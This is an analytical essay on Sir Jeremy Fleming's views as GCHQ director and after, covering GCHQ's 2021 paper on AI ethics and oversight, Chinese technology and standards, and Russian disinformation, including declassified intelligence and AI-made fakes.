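# Jeremy Fleming on artificial intelligence, disinformation and national security

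## Fleming's career and GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics

Sir Jeremy Fleming was Director of GCHQ (Government Communications Headquarters), the British agency that collects intelligence from electronic communications and is responsible for cyber security, from April 2017 to May 2023. He worked in accountancy before joining MI5, the domestic security service, in 1993. He worked on MI5's preparations for the 2012 London Olympics, according to the chair who introduced him at a Chatham House event, and became its deputy head in 2013. He gave his first public speech as GCHQ director in April 2018, and Tech Monitor (2018) quoted him describing himself as an optimist about technology. He then spoke often about China, disinformation, cyber operations and artificial intelligence (AI), and has continued to do so since leaving GCHQ for business.

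GCHQ takes its priorities from the National Security Council, which the Prime Minister chairs. By law, GCHQ may act to protect national security and the country's economic wellbeing, and to prevent and detect serious crime. In practice, it works on terrorism, hostile states, organised crime and child sexual abuse, and supports British troops. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defends British networks, manages major incidents and advises the public and business.

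Several bodies oversee GCHQ. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a Secretary of State must authorise an interception warrant and an independent Judicial Commissioner must approve it. The commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which also inspects how the agencies use their powers and has a panel of technologists to advise it. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines GCHQ's operations, policy and spending. Anyone who believes GCHQ has spied on them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the Information Commissioner's Office checks compliance with data protection law.

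The NCSC began work in October 2016 and the Queen opened it in February 2017, according to the preface to Hannigan (2019), a paper by Fleming's predecessor as GCHQ director, Robert Hannigan. Both dates fall before Fleming became director, though biographical notes, such as the Aspen Security Forum's speaker profile *Jeremy Fleming*, often credit him with founding the centre. He led GCHQ, its parent agency, for nearly all of the centre's first six and a half years, so it would be fair to say that he built it up, but not that he established it.

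### The licence to operate

In his keynote to the NCSC's annual conference in Glasgow, *Jeremy Fleming Speech At CYBERUK 2019* (2019), Fleming said a country that wants to be a cyber power must protect its citizens and businesses online, have laws and ethical rules that foster public trust, and be able to act against adversaries through cyberspace. Without that trust, he said, the agencies have no "licence to operate". He used this phrase for years, and his case for openness rests on it.

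Fleming gave his fullest answer on why obeying the law is not licence enough after leaving office, at a security conference in Munich in February 2025. According to The Record's *Intelligence agencies must explain what they do*, he distinguished what the law allows from how agencies actually work once a new generation of technology arrives. He said that politicians, overseers and the public struggle to follow how the agencies work, and that politicians gain little by raising the subject. He therefore wanted the agencies to explain "not exactly how they do stuff, but what they do". He said Britain had debated this about once a decade, most recently after Edward Snowden, a contractor for American intelligence, leaked details of mass surveillance in 2013, and he wanted the debate to happen much more often.

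Newspapers had just reported that the government had secretly ordered Apple to keep encrypted iCloud accounts accessible to the authorities, and ministers would neither confirm nor deny that the order existed. The Record quotes no criticism of the order from Fleming, but a policy of silence about such orders is hard to reconcile with his principle. The licence metaphor also has a weakness, because the public cannot withdraw consent to things it never sees as easily as an issuer can revoke an ordinary licence. The public therefore has to rely mostly on the overseers.

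In practice, openness also meant partnership with industry. GCHQ announced a Manchester centre on the day of Fleming's 2018 speech, and he later described the office there as a way to tap into the city's technology firms. The NCSC brought in private-sector staff to work alongside its own under a scheme called Industry 100, and in 2019 Fleming said its analysts could now pass time-critical secret information to those who needed it within seconds. In the *Director's 2021 Vincent Briscoe Lecture*, at Imperial College London, he said that more than 40 start-ups had completed GCHQ's accelerator programmes, which offer mentoring and support, and that together they had created over 500 jobs and raised £100 million. He also said that CyberFirst, a scheme of courses and competitions for young people, had reached more than 140,000 pupils, and that over 90 per cent of its bursary students went straight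 into full-time cyber security jobs after graduating. These are GCHQ's own counts, with no comparison group, so they show the size of the effort but not how many of those firms and graduates would have done as well without it.

### The paper

GCHQ applied the same argument to AI on 25 February 2021, when it published *Pioneering a New National Security*, a paper of about forty pages on the ethics of AI in its own work. Fleming wrote the foreword, and GCHQ wrote the rest as an institution. The paper drew on guidance from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science and AI, and on a study that GCHQ had commissioned from RUSI, a defence and security think tank. That study, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva's *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020), rests largely on confidential interviews within the national security community. The researchers omitted or toned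 down some content in consultation with their partners, but maintained that this did not affect their findings.

GCHQ defined AI as software that learns to pick out "complex patterns in data", which an organisation can then use to forecast trends or to automate part of its work. The paper's example is a program that looks for disease in scans of the retina. A specialist labels a set of scans as healthy or diseased, and the program tries different algorithms until its predictions match the labels. The developer then tests the chosen algorithm on labelled scans that it has not processed before. The program's results depend heavily on the scans it is given. Much of the ethical discussion, which GCHQ arranged under four headings, follows from that.

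*Fairness* covers skewed training data, which can make voice or face recognition work best for white men. It also covers designers' choices about which facts about people to feed in, and results that unreasonably burden one group. GCHQ promised to document what fairness would mean in each project and check outputs for discrimination throughout a system's life.

*Empowerment* is about whether software helps people decide or quietly decides for them. *Transparency and accountability* deals with the "black box" problem, which arises because a deep neural network may contain billions of adjustable parts and nobody can fully explain why it gave a particular answer. GCHQ conceded that these opaque methods are often among the most powerful it has. It proposed to test them for reliability, show non-specialist users the margins of error, and plan each system's upkeep, since a program that recognised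 malicious software well a few years ago will do worse today. Two GCHQ officials, Jo Cavan and Paul Killworth, had gone a little further in an about:intel article in October 2019, writing that they expected controls on letting AI learn by itself as a black box, "however analytically powerful that might be".

Under *privacy*, GCHQ set out two legal tests, which its staff must apply once when they use operational data to train or test a system and again when they run the system on real intelligence data. Necessity means that the work serves a valid intelligence requirement under the 1994 Act that governs GCHQ and there is no reasonable prospect of getting the information another way. Proportionality means weighing the intrusion against the value of what it would yield, case by case, and interfering as little as possible. Applying the tests twice matters because, as Babuta and colleagues had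 pointed out, British authorisation concentrates on collecting data, while a new analytical method can make data already held far more revealing.

At the end of the paper, GCHQ said it was developing training for all staff and an AI Ethical Code of Practice for its software developers. It also promised more varied recruitment and a review of internal governance that would give staff a way to escalate novel or difficult uses of AI.

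### A firewall and a suspect

The most useful passage in the paper concerns the "human in the loop", the idea that a person should make or confirm each decision. Two cases show where GCHQ did and did not apply this idea.

A system that guards a network can learn what normal traffic looks like, detect an unusual surge that may be an attack, and block it. An attack can do its damage in moments, and GCHQ remarked that few analysts would want a firewall to wait until someone could be found to confirm the decision. The system therefore acts without waiting for approval, and people control it earlier, when they design, test and update it. GCHQ gave speed as the reason. Two other reasons fit, though the paper does not spell them out for this case. The task is narrow with fairly quick feedback, and an engineer can usually unblock a connection that the system blocked by mistake.

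When software searches messages and contacts to identify possible traffickers or terrorists, GCHQ wanted it to provide what the agency called augmented intelligence. The software gathers material from several sources and flags what looks significant, then an analyst reviews it alongside other evidence before anyone acts. There is normally time for this review, and a mistake may subject an innocent person to surveillance or worse. GCHQ must also be able to explain such decisions to its overseers, which it cannot do by citing the output of software whose reasoning is opaque.

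The RUSI researchers' further reason was that terrorist attacks are rare and the people who commit them have little in common, so a program has few past cases to learn from. Babuta and colleagues concluded that trying to predict individual behaviour in this way was "neither feasible nor desirable". Because attacks are rare, even a very accurate system would produce many false alarms. If it screened a million people, ten of whom were planning an attack, and correctly classified 99 per cent of both the guilty and the innocent, it would flag nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people.

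The two cases are not fully distinct, because an analyst can review only what the software flags, and its sorting therefore determines which items go unreviewed. Babuta and colleagues worried that this might cause case-specific context to be "screened out", and that busy staff might defer to the software until decisions were effectively automated. GCHQ's answer was training and visible error margins, which should help with deference but don't address the items that analysts never see.

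GCHQ's wording also leaves room for AI to make decisions about people in the future. It wrote that AI was "not yet sophisticated enough" to make such decisions independently, an argument that weakens as the software improves. GCHQ's case for keeping the analyst would have been stronger if it had relied on the need to account for decisions that intrude on people's lives, because better software does not reduce that need in the same way.

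GCHQ underestimated how much the software would improve. It wrote that computers with general intelligence, like HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, remained science fiction, and that engineers would not build machines that could truly replace humans "at least for the foreseeable future". This was a common view at the time. Babuta and colleagues described general AI as "many decades away", if anyone could build it at all, and their example of rapid progress in language was GPT-2, an OpenAI program from 2019 that could write coherent paragraphs. As of late 2026, general-purpose models can often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. People still argue over whether that counts as general intelligence, but GCHQ's claim that AI could handle only "very limited, tightly-defined problems" is no longer true.

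### Testing the safeguards

GCHQ called British law and oversight in this field "rigorous and world-class". It relied mainly on the judgment of Joe Cannataci, the United Nations special rapporteur on privacy, who after a review in 2018 placed British controls among the most sophisticated in the world. The paper does not mention that in the same year the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain's bulk interception of communications.

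Human rights specialists were among the paper's early critics. In a response on about:intel, a site for debate about intelligence and surveillance, they welcomed GCHQ's openness but objected that ethics is not a system of governance. GCHQ had described fairness as something we all recognise but would struggle to define. The critics argued that human rights law already has definitions of harm, decades of case law and routes to a remedy, and that GCHQ could have organised its approach around those. They also thought GCHQ read necessity too narrowly, because a tool might be the only way to get a piece of information and still be unacceptable in a democratic society.

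That second objection is partly right. GCHQ referred to legitimate aims in a democratic society and to rights other than privacy when it discussed interception warrants elsewhere in the paper. But the AI test it gave its analysts to apply day to day includes neither.

A more serious setback came three months after publication, when the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights gave final judgment in *Big Brother Watch v UK* on 25 May 2021. Campaigners and journalists had brought the case after the Snowden leaks. The judges accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk if safeguards cover the whole process, but found that Britain's did not. A minister had authorised the warrants without independent approval, applications had not set out the categories of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval. The court also found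 too little protection for journalists' confidential material.

All this concerned the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, and the government replied that the 2016 Act had already replaced much of it. The reply is good on independent approval, which Judicial Commissioners now provide. It is weaker on journalism, because the government itself proposed an order in 2023 to amend the 2016 Act, as the gap the court had identified was still there.

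The judgment also bears on whether a machine can invade anyone's privacy, a question that matters more as AI spreads. When Liberty, a civil rights group, challenged the 2016 Act in an earlier case, the government argued that no "meaningful" intrusion occurs until someone selects data for examination. Liberty called this "dangerous and artificial". If the government is right, AI protects privacy, because fewer people see personal data. GCHQ reported both views in its paper without choosing between them. The Grand Chamber took a middle position. It held that the right to privacy applies at every stage, including automatic filtering, and that the interference grows as the process moves towards a human reader. So GCHQ cannot treat machine analysis as free of intrusion, though it can argue that such analysis intrudes less than human examination.

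Parliament changed the rules again with the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* says the Act added new safeguards and oversight functions. The Act also created a lighter regime for large collections of personal data in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, which the agencies had wanted partly for training AI. Once a Judicial Commissioner has approved a category of such data, an agency no longer needs outside approval for each dataset it adds to that category, though it must still judge each one necessary and proportionate, as GCHQ promised in 2021. Ministers argued that companies and universities already use this kind of material freely and that the old procedure was disproportionate to the intrusion. Privacy groups replied that the test is vague and that people do not give up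 their privacy in everything they post in public.

The government's general defence is that the overseers look closely and are mostly satisfied. In December 2025 it told Parliament that the Commissioner's report for 2024 was positive about the use of investigatory powers. Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025) reproduces the statement. IPCO's summary is more mixed and lists continued concerns about outdated computer systems for managing intercepted material. In 2019 IPCO reprimanded MI5 for handling personal data unlawfully, then a few months later praised how quickly it had fixed the problems. That episode can be read as proof that oversight works or as proof that the safeguards had failed before the inspectors arrived, and both readings seem fair.

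There is no known public version of the promised code of practice. GCHQ described it as an internal policy with supporting guidance, so it may never have meant to release the text. The government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* is a separate document about protecting AI systems from attack. The closest public equivalent is an aid for judging whether an AI model is a proportionate tool, which the overseer, IPCO, published in spring 2025. IPCO's technology panel wrote the aid, which has four stages: whether AI suits the task, how sensitive and biased the training data is, what humans inspect while the model runs, and who sees the results and reports any harm. IPCO (2025) says the aid does not replace the legal test of proportionality.

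## China and the control of technology: the 2021 Imperial and 2022 RUSI lectures

Fleming gave his Vincent Briscoe lecture online from GCHQ's headquarters in Cheltenham, two months after the agency published its AI paper. He spoke about who would control the technologies that Britain depends on. In his account, the West used to develop and own most new technology. Investment opened markets, which funded more research, and the countries involved could usually agree on a single set of global standards because they shared values. Fleming said that leadership was now moving east, and that states like China were using "all elements of state power" to influence design and dominate markets.

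Technical standards matter because they fix design choices for everyone who uses them. If a standard for traffic sensors requires each one to report the number plates of passing cars, when a simple count would do, every city that buys compatible equipment gets a system that can follow drivers, whether or not it wanted one. Fleming's example was the smart city, which he thought should know "everything about things, but nothing about individuals". He said there had been concerted campaigns to dominate the bodies that write such standards. He warned that without action the West would no longer shape the key technologies it relied on, and that it therefore faced a "moment of reckoning".

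A standard has less control over how technology is used than this suggests, since a city council can buy the sensors and still refuse to store the number plates. Western leadership doesn't guarantee liberal values either. Fleming conceded that companies shape standards to suit their commercial interests, which don't always match those of ordinary citizens. His argument works better as a claim that bad designs are easier to correct in a democracy, where people can fight them through courts, elections and a free press, which people in China mostly lack.

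In the 2021 Imperial lecture, Fleming compared Russia to a flaw in one phone app, which may be serious, but the phone's owner can probably use a different app. China, he said, had the potential to control the "global operating system", the software that every app runs on and that the owner cannot easily replace. The comparison was only about technology, and in the same lecture he called Russia the most acute threat to Britain's security. Even so, it makes Russia sound easier to avoid than it was for Ukraine, which Russia invaded ten months later.

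### Which technologies a country should own

Fleming did not want Britain to make everything itself. He described a pyramid with three levels:

- At the top are a very few technologies that Britain must control, such as parts of the cryptography that protects its most sensitive secrets. The government can secure these through its own purchasing, by supporting British firms, or by using its legal powers to block hostile foreign investment.
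- In the middle is a broader group for which Britain needs several suppliers, typically from countries that share its values. British firms should be among them, and engineers should build in security from the start.
- Everything else can come from the open market. The government's job there is to use the country's buying power to get consumers a good deal and safe products.

5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, fits the middle level. It doesn't belong at the top because Britain had no large 5G equipment maker of its own and Fleming reserved that level for very few things. It is too important for the bottom because essential services depend on mobile networks, and a hostile supplier might spy on them or disrupt them. The encryption protecting secret government traffic would still belong at the top, and most handsets at the bottom.

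By 2020 it was too late to follow the middle level's advice. Ministers first gave the Chinese company Huawei a role in the network, then excluded it after the United States imposed sanctions. Lawless reports in the Associated Press article *UK cyber-intelligence chief says China's growing power is a top security issue* that they ordered operators to remove its equipment by 2027. This got rid of a supplier that ministers distrusted but left operators choosing mainly between Ericsson and Nokia. When only two or three firms make something, a government may have to choose between having trusted suppliers and having many.

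In an interview for the BBC's *GCHQ chief warns of tech 'moment of reckoning'*, Fleming said the West had lost the 5G argument "a decade ago", when it decided not to invest in the underlying infrastructure. If he is right, governments have to sort technologies into the pyramid's levels about ten years before they buy them, when it is much harder to know which ones will matter, and the pyramid includes no method for doing that.

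### Strength and fear

Fleming returned to the subject on 11 October 2022 in *If China is the Question, What is the Answer?* (Fleming, 2022), the annual security lecture at the think tank RUSI. Despite the war in Ukraine, he called China's use of technology "the national security issue that will define our future". He directed his criticism at the Chinese Communist Party and said that Britain had no quarrel with China's people or its growth.

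Fleming argued that the Chinese Communist Party acts from both strength and fear. It has money, scientists, a huge market and a closed one-party system that can direct all three. But it fears its own citizens, free speech, free trade, open standards and alliances between democracies. It therefore uses its strength to control people rather than to release their potential, and treats other countries as possible adversaries or clients.

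He applied this to surveillance too. The British debate about the agencies' licence to operate had led to new legislation and stronger safeguards. He believed Beijing had instead learned from the same period how much it could gain by spying online. He alleged that it had tried to redirect data flowing around the Indo-Pacific towards interception points inside China, and to steal data from critical infrastructure in countries that sold it raw materials or hosted allied bases.

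The idea of strength and fear explains why a rising power might behave defensively, but it is hard to test, because anything impressive China builds can be read as strength and anything it restricts as fear. Fleming's three main examples are more useful, because in each he described how a technology would give the Party control.

### New IP, the digital yuan and BeiDou

New IP was a proposal to redesign the Internet Protocol, the rules by which computers address and forward data. Fleming said it went to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, in 2018. It appeared to come from Chinese industry, but he thought the state was behind it because, he said, big Chinese technology firms rarely act in this area without direction from the Party. He objected that new systems would work less well with existing ones, which would fragment the internet. He also said power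 would move from today's mix of companies, engineers, civil society and governments towards governments alone, which could then track users more easily.

New IP had already failed to gain acceptance at the ITU when Fleming spoke, and he gave Britain some of the credit. He expected similar ideas to appear in other standards bodies. The wider dispute has continued, and CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU's conference in November 2026 left questions about its role in internet governance unresolved. *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general* (Pham, 2026) reports that the same conference re-elected Bogdan-Martin, the ITU's American head, with 164 of 173 votes. A majority that large must include many countries that are not close American allies, which makes it hard to argue that China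 has captured the organisation.

The digital yuan is an electronic currency issued by China's central bank. Fleming acknowledged that it makes payments more efficient, but said China was introducing it in a way that let the state monitor citizens and forced companies to use it. He also thought it might one day help China evade some sanctions. Sanctions work largely because international payments pass through banks and currencies that Western governments can reach, and a payment network run from Beijing would give China another route. In a Financial Times interview in late 2021, which the NZ Herald reprinted, he had also worried about foreign visitors, because China hoped they would use the currency at the Beijing Winter Olympics. About 140 million people and businesses had signed up by then, according to the central bank.

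Global Times' *UK spy chief's so-called 'China tech threat' a baseless accusation* (2022) answered the privacy charge by citing a central bank official's promise that the digital yuan would fully respect privacy. On sanctions, it quoted Xiang Ligang, the head of an industry association, who asked why other countries should not take precautions when some Western countries impose unilateral sanctions. Xiang was defending the aim that Fleming had alleged, so the two sides disagree less about what the currency might do than about whether China is entitled to do it. The privacy charge remains the stronger one, because a promise from the body that runs the system is worth little without independent oversight.

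BeiDou is China's satellite navigation system, a rival to the American GPS. Fleming said the Party had used every means it had to make Chinese people and firms adopt it, and to build it into exports to more than 120 countries. He accepted that on its own this might look like "sharp-elbowed competition", but added that many believed China was also developing anti-satellite weapons, with a doctrine of denying other countries access to space in a war. He did not explain the connection, but a country with its own navigation system would lose less if it attacked other countries' systems.

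The Associated Press combined these points and reported that BeiDou itself could contain an anti-satellite capability. Global Times repeated that claim and then dismissed it, so part of the Chinese rebuttal addressed something Fleming had not said.

He also mentioned fears that BeiDou could track individuals. According to Computing's *GCHQ chief Sir Jeremy Fleming warns of threats posed by Chinese technology*, he added that its data were openly available to the Chinese state. An ordinary navigation receiver, however, only picks up satellite signals and works out its own position, without sending that position to the satellites. Someone can track the user only if the device also transmits, as a phone does through its apps or as BeiDou's own short-message service requires. The danger therefore comes mostly from the phone or vehicle that contains the receiver, as it does with GPS.

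### The patent figures

To show China's scientific strength, Fleming said that it had led the world in patent filings for a decade and accounted for 43 per cent of all applications in 2019. The figure comes from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), another United Nations agency, but it covers all applications received by China's patent office, including those from foreign applicants. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2020* (2020) gives the office's share of the world total as 43.4 per cent. Chinese residents filed 88.8 per cent of the office's applications, or about 39 per cent of the world total, and their applications abroad would raise that share a little. Filings in China fell by 9.2 per cent in 2019, partly because of changes in Chinese regulation.

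The trend since then supports him. Applicants in China filed 1.9 million of the world's 3.9 million patent applications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026).

But an application is only a request for a patent, and filing one at home is cheap. Filing abroad costs more, so WIPO treats it as a better sign that an invention is valuable. WIPO's *Patents highlights* shows that America was still well ahead on that measure in 2024, with about 232,000 applications abroad against China's 124,000. Only 6.9 per cent of Chinese applications went abroad, by far the lowest share among the twenty countries that file most. China is closing the gap, though. Its foreign filings grew 3.6-fold in ten years, and in 2025 it filed 73,718 applications to America's 52,617 under the treaty that lets inventors begin an application in many countries at once,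 according to WIPO.

Both lectures were mainly about influence over standards, which none of these figures measures. Measuring that influence would require knowing whose proposals the standards bodies adopt, and the one proposal Fleming discussed in detail had failed.

### Public evidence and Chinese replies

Fleming said that nobody needed GCHQ's secret intelligence to see what China was doing. Much of what he described was public, including New IP, the digital currency and BeiDou's exports. But listeners had to take his word for his claims about motive and covert action, including the interception points. Lawless noted that GCHQ did not disclose the sources of its intelligence.

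China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected both lectures before Fleming delivered them, when reporters asked about advance accounts. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on April 23, 2021* (2021), it called his remarks at Imperial groundless and described countries like America and Britain as "empires of hacking and tapping". Asked about the RUSI lecture, it said in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 11, 2022* (2022) that China "does not force anyone into anything".

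A China Daily editorial, which the Macau Daily Times reprinted, went further. It complained that Fleming had offered no substantial evidence and suggested that he was bidding for money ahead of spending cuts. It also cited the Snowden leaks as evidence of American spying. The complaint about evidence is fair for his allegations of covert activity. The motive the editorial assigned to Fleming is as unproven as those he assigned to the Party. American spying, however extensive, does not show whether China spies too.

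### Whether Britain could do what he asked

Fleming wanted Britain to invest in quantum computing and other technologies where it needed an advantage, and to stay in the global market while recognising its risks. His example was the supply of advanced chips from Taiwan, which Britain could not reproduce at the same scale. He also wanted companies and universities to protect their research, and allies to offer poorer countries practical and affordable technology, since otherwise these countries would be "mortgaging the future" by buying cheap Chinese systems.

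He insisted that this was not "a call to exclude or marginalise China – even if we could". He wanted China to help write the rules from inside the global system, and to face consequences if it chose to disrupt it. He took the same approach when answering questions. The BBC's *Chinese technology poses major risk* reports that he would let a child use the Chinese-owned app TikTok after talking to them about personal data. He also wanted universities to keep welcoming Chinese students, with extra safeguards in fields such as AI and quantum computing.

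Julia Voo agreed with Fleming's diagnosis but doubted that Britain had the means to act on it. In RUSI's *The UK and the Chinese Technological Challenge*, published a week after the lecture, Voo wrote that few people in Britain understood both China and cyber policy, and that there was no regular way to bring them together. Civil servants tended to cover either the broad picture or narrow operational details. Voo proposed a scheme like the NCSC's Industry 100, but for policy experts from universities, think tanks and business.

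Voo also pointed out that each country has one vote at the ITU, so Britain and its usual allies cannot win there without countries such as India, and that China had won over many developing countries by offering a mix of price and function that they could not easily find elsewhere. China announced its Belt and Road infrastructure programme in 2013, but the G7 group of rich democracies did not announce its $600 billion alternative until 2022. This is the weakest part of Fleming's programme, because GCHQ can warn a government about the hidden risks of a cheap network but cannot fund a better one.

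### Threat, trading partner and the American question

In February 2026, Fleming said on The Rest Is Politics: Leading, a podcast presented by Alastair Campbell and Rory Stewart, that Britain had been "shy" about calling China a threat. He cited cyber attacks, the theft of secrets, unofficial police stations used to control Chinese people in Britain, and support for Russia's war. He also said that Britain needed an economic relationship with China and did not have to choose between prosperity and security.

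Stewart asked how a minister should decide in practice, for example when an energy company wants to buy Chinese wind turbines that it thinks are 30 per cent cheaper. Fleming refined the pyramid a little in his answer, saying that ministers should first ask how important the sector is to the country, then what weaknesses the purchase would introduce, and then whether safe trade is possible or Britain should do more for itself. He did not assume that "China equals bad", and he thought the idea of a single button that could turn off all the lights was science fiction.

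He was similarly relaxed about China's plan for a large new embassy in London. He called it a reasonable-sized building and thought one site was probably better than five. He dismissed critics' warnings that Chinese spies could tap a nearby fibre-optic cable as "a load of nonsense", saying the authorities know where the cables run and might notice a tunnelling machine. Chinese espionage in Britain was significant, he said, but the embassy would not be its main base.

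The sharpest disagreement was about America. Campbell said that most of a business audience had recently named the United States as a bigger threat to global security than China. Fleming was "appalled and slightly horrified", and called the comparison with China "completely wrong". He did dislike some of the Trump administration's actions and its tone, and he worried that politics seemed to be driving the turnover of leaders at America's National Security Agency, GCHQ's closest partner.

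Stewart replied that a threat depends on capability and probability as well as intent. America controls the dollar and supplies Britain's cloud computing and probably its future AI systems. Britain's nuclear weapons also depend on America. Stewart argued that this gives America far more leverage over Britain than China has, and that President Trump had shown over tariffs and Greenland that he was willing to use such leverage.

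Fleming's earlier reasoning supports Stewart. In 2021 Fleming had worried about China's *potential* to control the operating system, and the operating systems on most British phones come from Apple and Google. GCHQ had reportedly signed a contract for Amazon to host the British agencies' classified data. Fleming would not discuss that deal with the Financial Times, but he said British intelligence could not close itself off from the world's best technology. His pyramid treats suppliers from countries with shared values as the safe choice, so it does not answer Stewart's question about what happens when such a country starts to use its position against its friends.

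Fleming told Stewart that he "sort of" agreed. With hindsight, he said, "we have created too many dependencies across Europe" and paid too little attention to resilience. But he defended the people who had made those choices. He said that when America was the only superpower, relying on it had been in Britain's interest, and choosing otherwise would have been very hard.

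## Disinformation and offensive cyber operations

Fleming turned to Russia, the more immediate threat, in *Director GCHQ's speech on global security amid war in Ukraine* (2022). He gave the speech at the Australian National University in Canberra on 31 March, five weeks after the invasion. He began his observations about the war with what he called the information front.

Abroad, he said, Russia uses state media, online media and agents of influence (people who promote its interests without declaring the connection) to hide its motives and justify its military actions. He had seen the same methods in Syria. They spread particular falsehoods and also lead audiences to mistrust evidence in general. At home, he said, the Russian government controls the press and internet access and closes down opposition voices so that Russians don't find out about the low morale, failing logistics and heavy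 casualties in the war. Fleming thought "the most dangerous disinformation war" was taking place inside Russia. A government that can hide such problems from its own people can probably keep fighting for longer.

Fleming thought Ukraine was winning the argument abroad, and praised President Zelensky's messages as quick and well tailored to each audience. Britain contributed a new Government Information Cell, which he said dealt in "facts, not falsehoods". It brought together staff from across government to identify and rebut Kremlin disinformation aimed at British and international audiences.

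### Releasing secrets early

Many of those facts came from secret intelligence. Before the war, Western governments warned that Russia would invade and that it was preparing false-flag operations, incidents it would stage and blame on Ukraine as an excuse for invading. Later they said that Russia planned to accuse Ukraine falsely of using banned chemical weapons. Fleming called the pace and scale of these releases unprecedented. He welcomed them "unreservedly", because he thought intelligence was only worth collecting if someone used it.

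Early disclosure warns people before they see the disinformation. Suppose Russia intends to film a staged explosion and present it as a Ukrainian attack. If officials have described the plan a week earlier, editors who receive the film have a reason to check it before publishing, and Russia must either drop the idea or show the film to people who expect a fake. A rebuttal issued afterwards has to persuade people who already believe the film.

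Releasing intelligence carries risks that Fleming did not address when he said "unreservedly". A government that reads its own plans in a foreign newspaper will look for the leak, and may find the agent or close the channel. He acknowledged this risk in his 2026 interview on The Rest Is Politics: Leading, where he described talking about capabilities without giving up secret sources as "a really difficult tightrope". Mistakes also damage trust in later warnings, as Britain learned after much of its 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons proved wrong. Officials choose what to release, so the public is unlikely to see intelligence that embarrasses its own side.

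Anyone could check the warning of invasion once the tanks crossed the border, but the other two are much harder to check. If a predicted fake never appears, the release may have prevented it, or Russia may never have planned it, so a successful release tends to remove the evidence that it was accurate. In the Canberra speech, Fleming also made the hard-to-check claims that Russian soldiers had sabotaged their own equipment and that President Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him the truth. The second claim may well be right, but outsiders had no way to confirm it and Britain had an obvious interest in spreading it.

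The warnings did not stop the invasion. Fleming noted that 141 countries condemned it at the United Nations and that NATO was more united than ever. But the invasion itself would have caused much of that response without any declassified intelligence, so it is hard to say how much the releases added.

Moldova is a more recent comparison. Its officials document Russian campaigns and publish what they can, and the president has presented some of the findings in person. Ana Revenco, who runs the country's centre for countering disinformation, described the approach to British MPs in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation Diplomacy* (2026). She said that by the time her analysts have identified a network of false accounts, its posts have already reached people, and removing the accounts then has "almost zero" impact. This supports Fleming's preference for pre-empting disinformation,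 though Revenco gave no figure for how many minds the publicity had changed.

### What AI has added

GCHQ had expected AI to make the problem worse. In its 2021 AI paper, GCHQ listed several ways in which states could use the technology:

- They could automate false content, including deepfakes, which are fabricated video or audio of real people.
- They could put chatbots into public debates under invented identities.
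- They could analyse people's profiles and send each person tailored political messages.
- They could interfere with the algorithms that decide what users see.

It suggested that AI could also help defend against disinformation by checking claims against trusted sources, detecting deepfakes, and finding and blocking networks of machine-generated accounts. AI could trace the "troll farms" behind these accounts so that Britain could mount online operations in response.

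The list is still a good description of what states try. Revenco said that Russia used deepfakes, AI-generated posts and thousands of false accounts against Moldova's 2025 parliamentary elections, along with cruder fakes, imitation government websites and online polls designed to plant hostile ideas. The campaign also included illicit party funding, pressure over energy supplies and cyber attacks. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, told the same committee that attackers sent 898 million hits at Moldova's electoral commission as the results came in. He assumed they were trying to stop the commission from reporting the results.

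Evidence that AI fakes change votes is weaker. Martin cited research on the 2024 elections by Sam Stockwell of CETaS, a centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Stockwell found 16 fakes that gained some attention in Britain and 11 in France, mostly in small communities where they reinforced what people already believed. Martin thought a fake in Slovakia's 2023 election, which prominent people had spread, was among the most striking cases of a digital intervention that seemed to matter. When a fake recording of London's mayor circulated before a pro-Palestinian march in November 2023, the Conservative government, the mayor's political opponents, quickly helped to publicise that it was false. Martin did not know who had made either fake.

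In August 2024, the Australian company CyberCX reported on apparently Chinese accounts that were trying to sow distrust in American politics. When other users replied to them, some answered that, as AI-generated bots, they were not allowed to respond. This failure offers little reassurance, because language models have improved a great deal since then and Martin expected China to get better at this.

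GCHQ's proposed defences have a gap, because disinformation campaigns can use genuine material. In 2019, Russian intelligence stole a British document about trade talks with America and slowly spread it online. A fact-checking program would have passed the document because it was authentic. It became an issue in that year's general election because it appeared to show that American companies might gain access to the National Health Service. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said she was one of the politicians who publicised it and had not known it was stolen.

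Moldova's analysts avoid part of this difficulty by looking at how accounts behave rather than what they post, which also protects free speech. Martin favoured labels that record who made a file and who altered it. Neither method requires a government to decide what is true, whereas checking claims against "trusted sources" may.

### Russia and the Brexit referendum

It is unresolved whether Russia interfered in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. On the 2026 podcast, Alastair Campbell said to Fleming that nobody knew because nobody had told the agencies to look. Fleming, who was deputy head of MI5 at the time of the vote, conceded that there had been "some catching up to do" in understanding how misinformation could work at scale. But he said the agencies "certainly were not blind to that sort of threat", that Parliament's oversight committee had asked them about it,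 and that people should expect them to have taken it seriously. When Campbell suggested the agencies had done the work and kept quiet, Fleming told him not to draw that conclusion either.

This is hard to reconcile with the Intelligence and Security Committee's Russia report, published in July 2020. The committee found that the government had neither seen nor sought evidence of successful interference in British democratic processes. It described the defence of those processes as a "hot potato" that no single organisation wanted to take on, and complained that MI5 had at first answered its request for written evidence with six lines of text. It wanted the agencies to assess possible interference in the referendum and publish a summary, as American agencies had done after the 2016 presidential election. The government replied that it had seen no evidence of successful interference and that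 an assessment was unnecessary.

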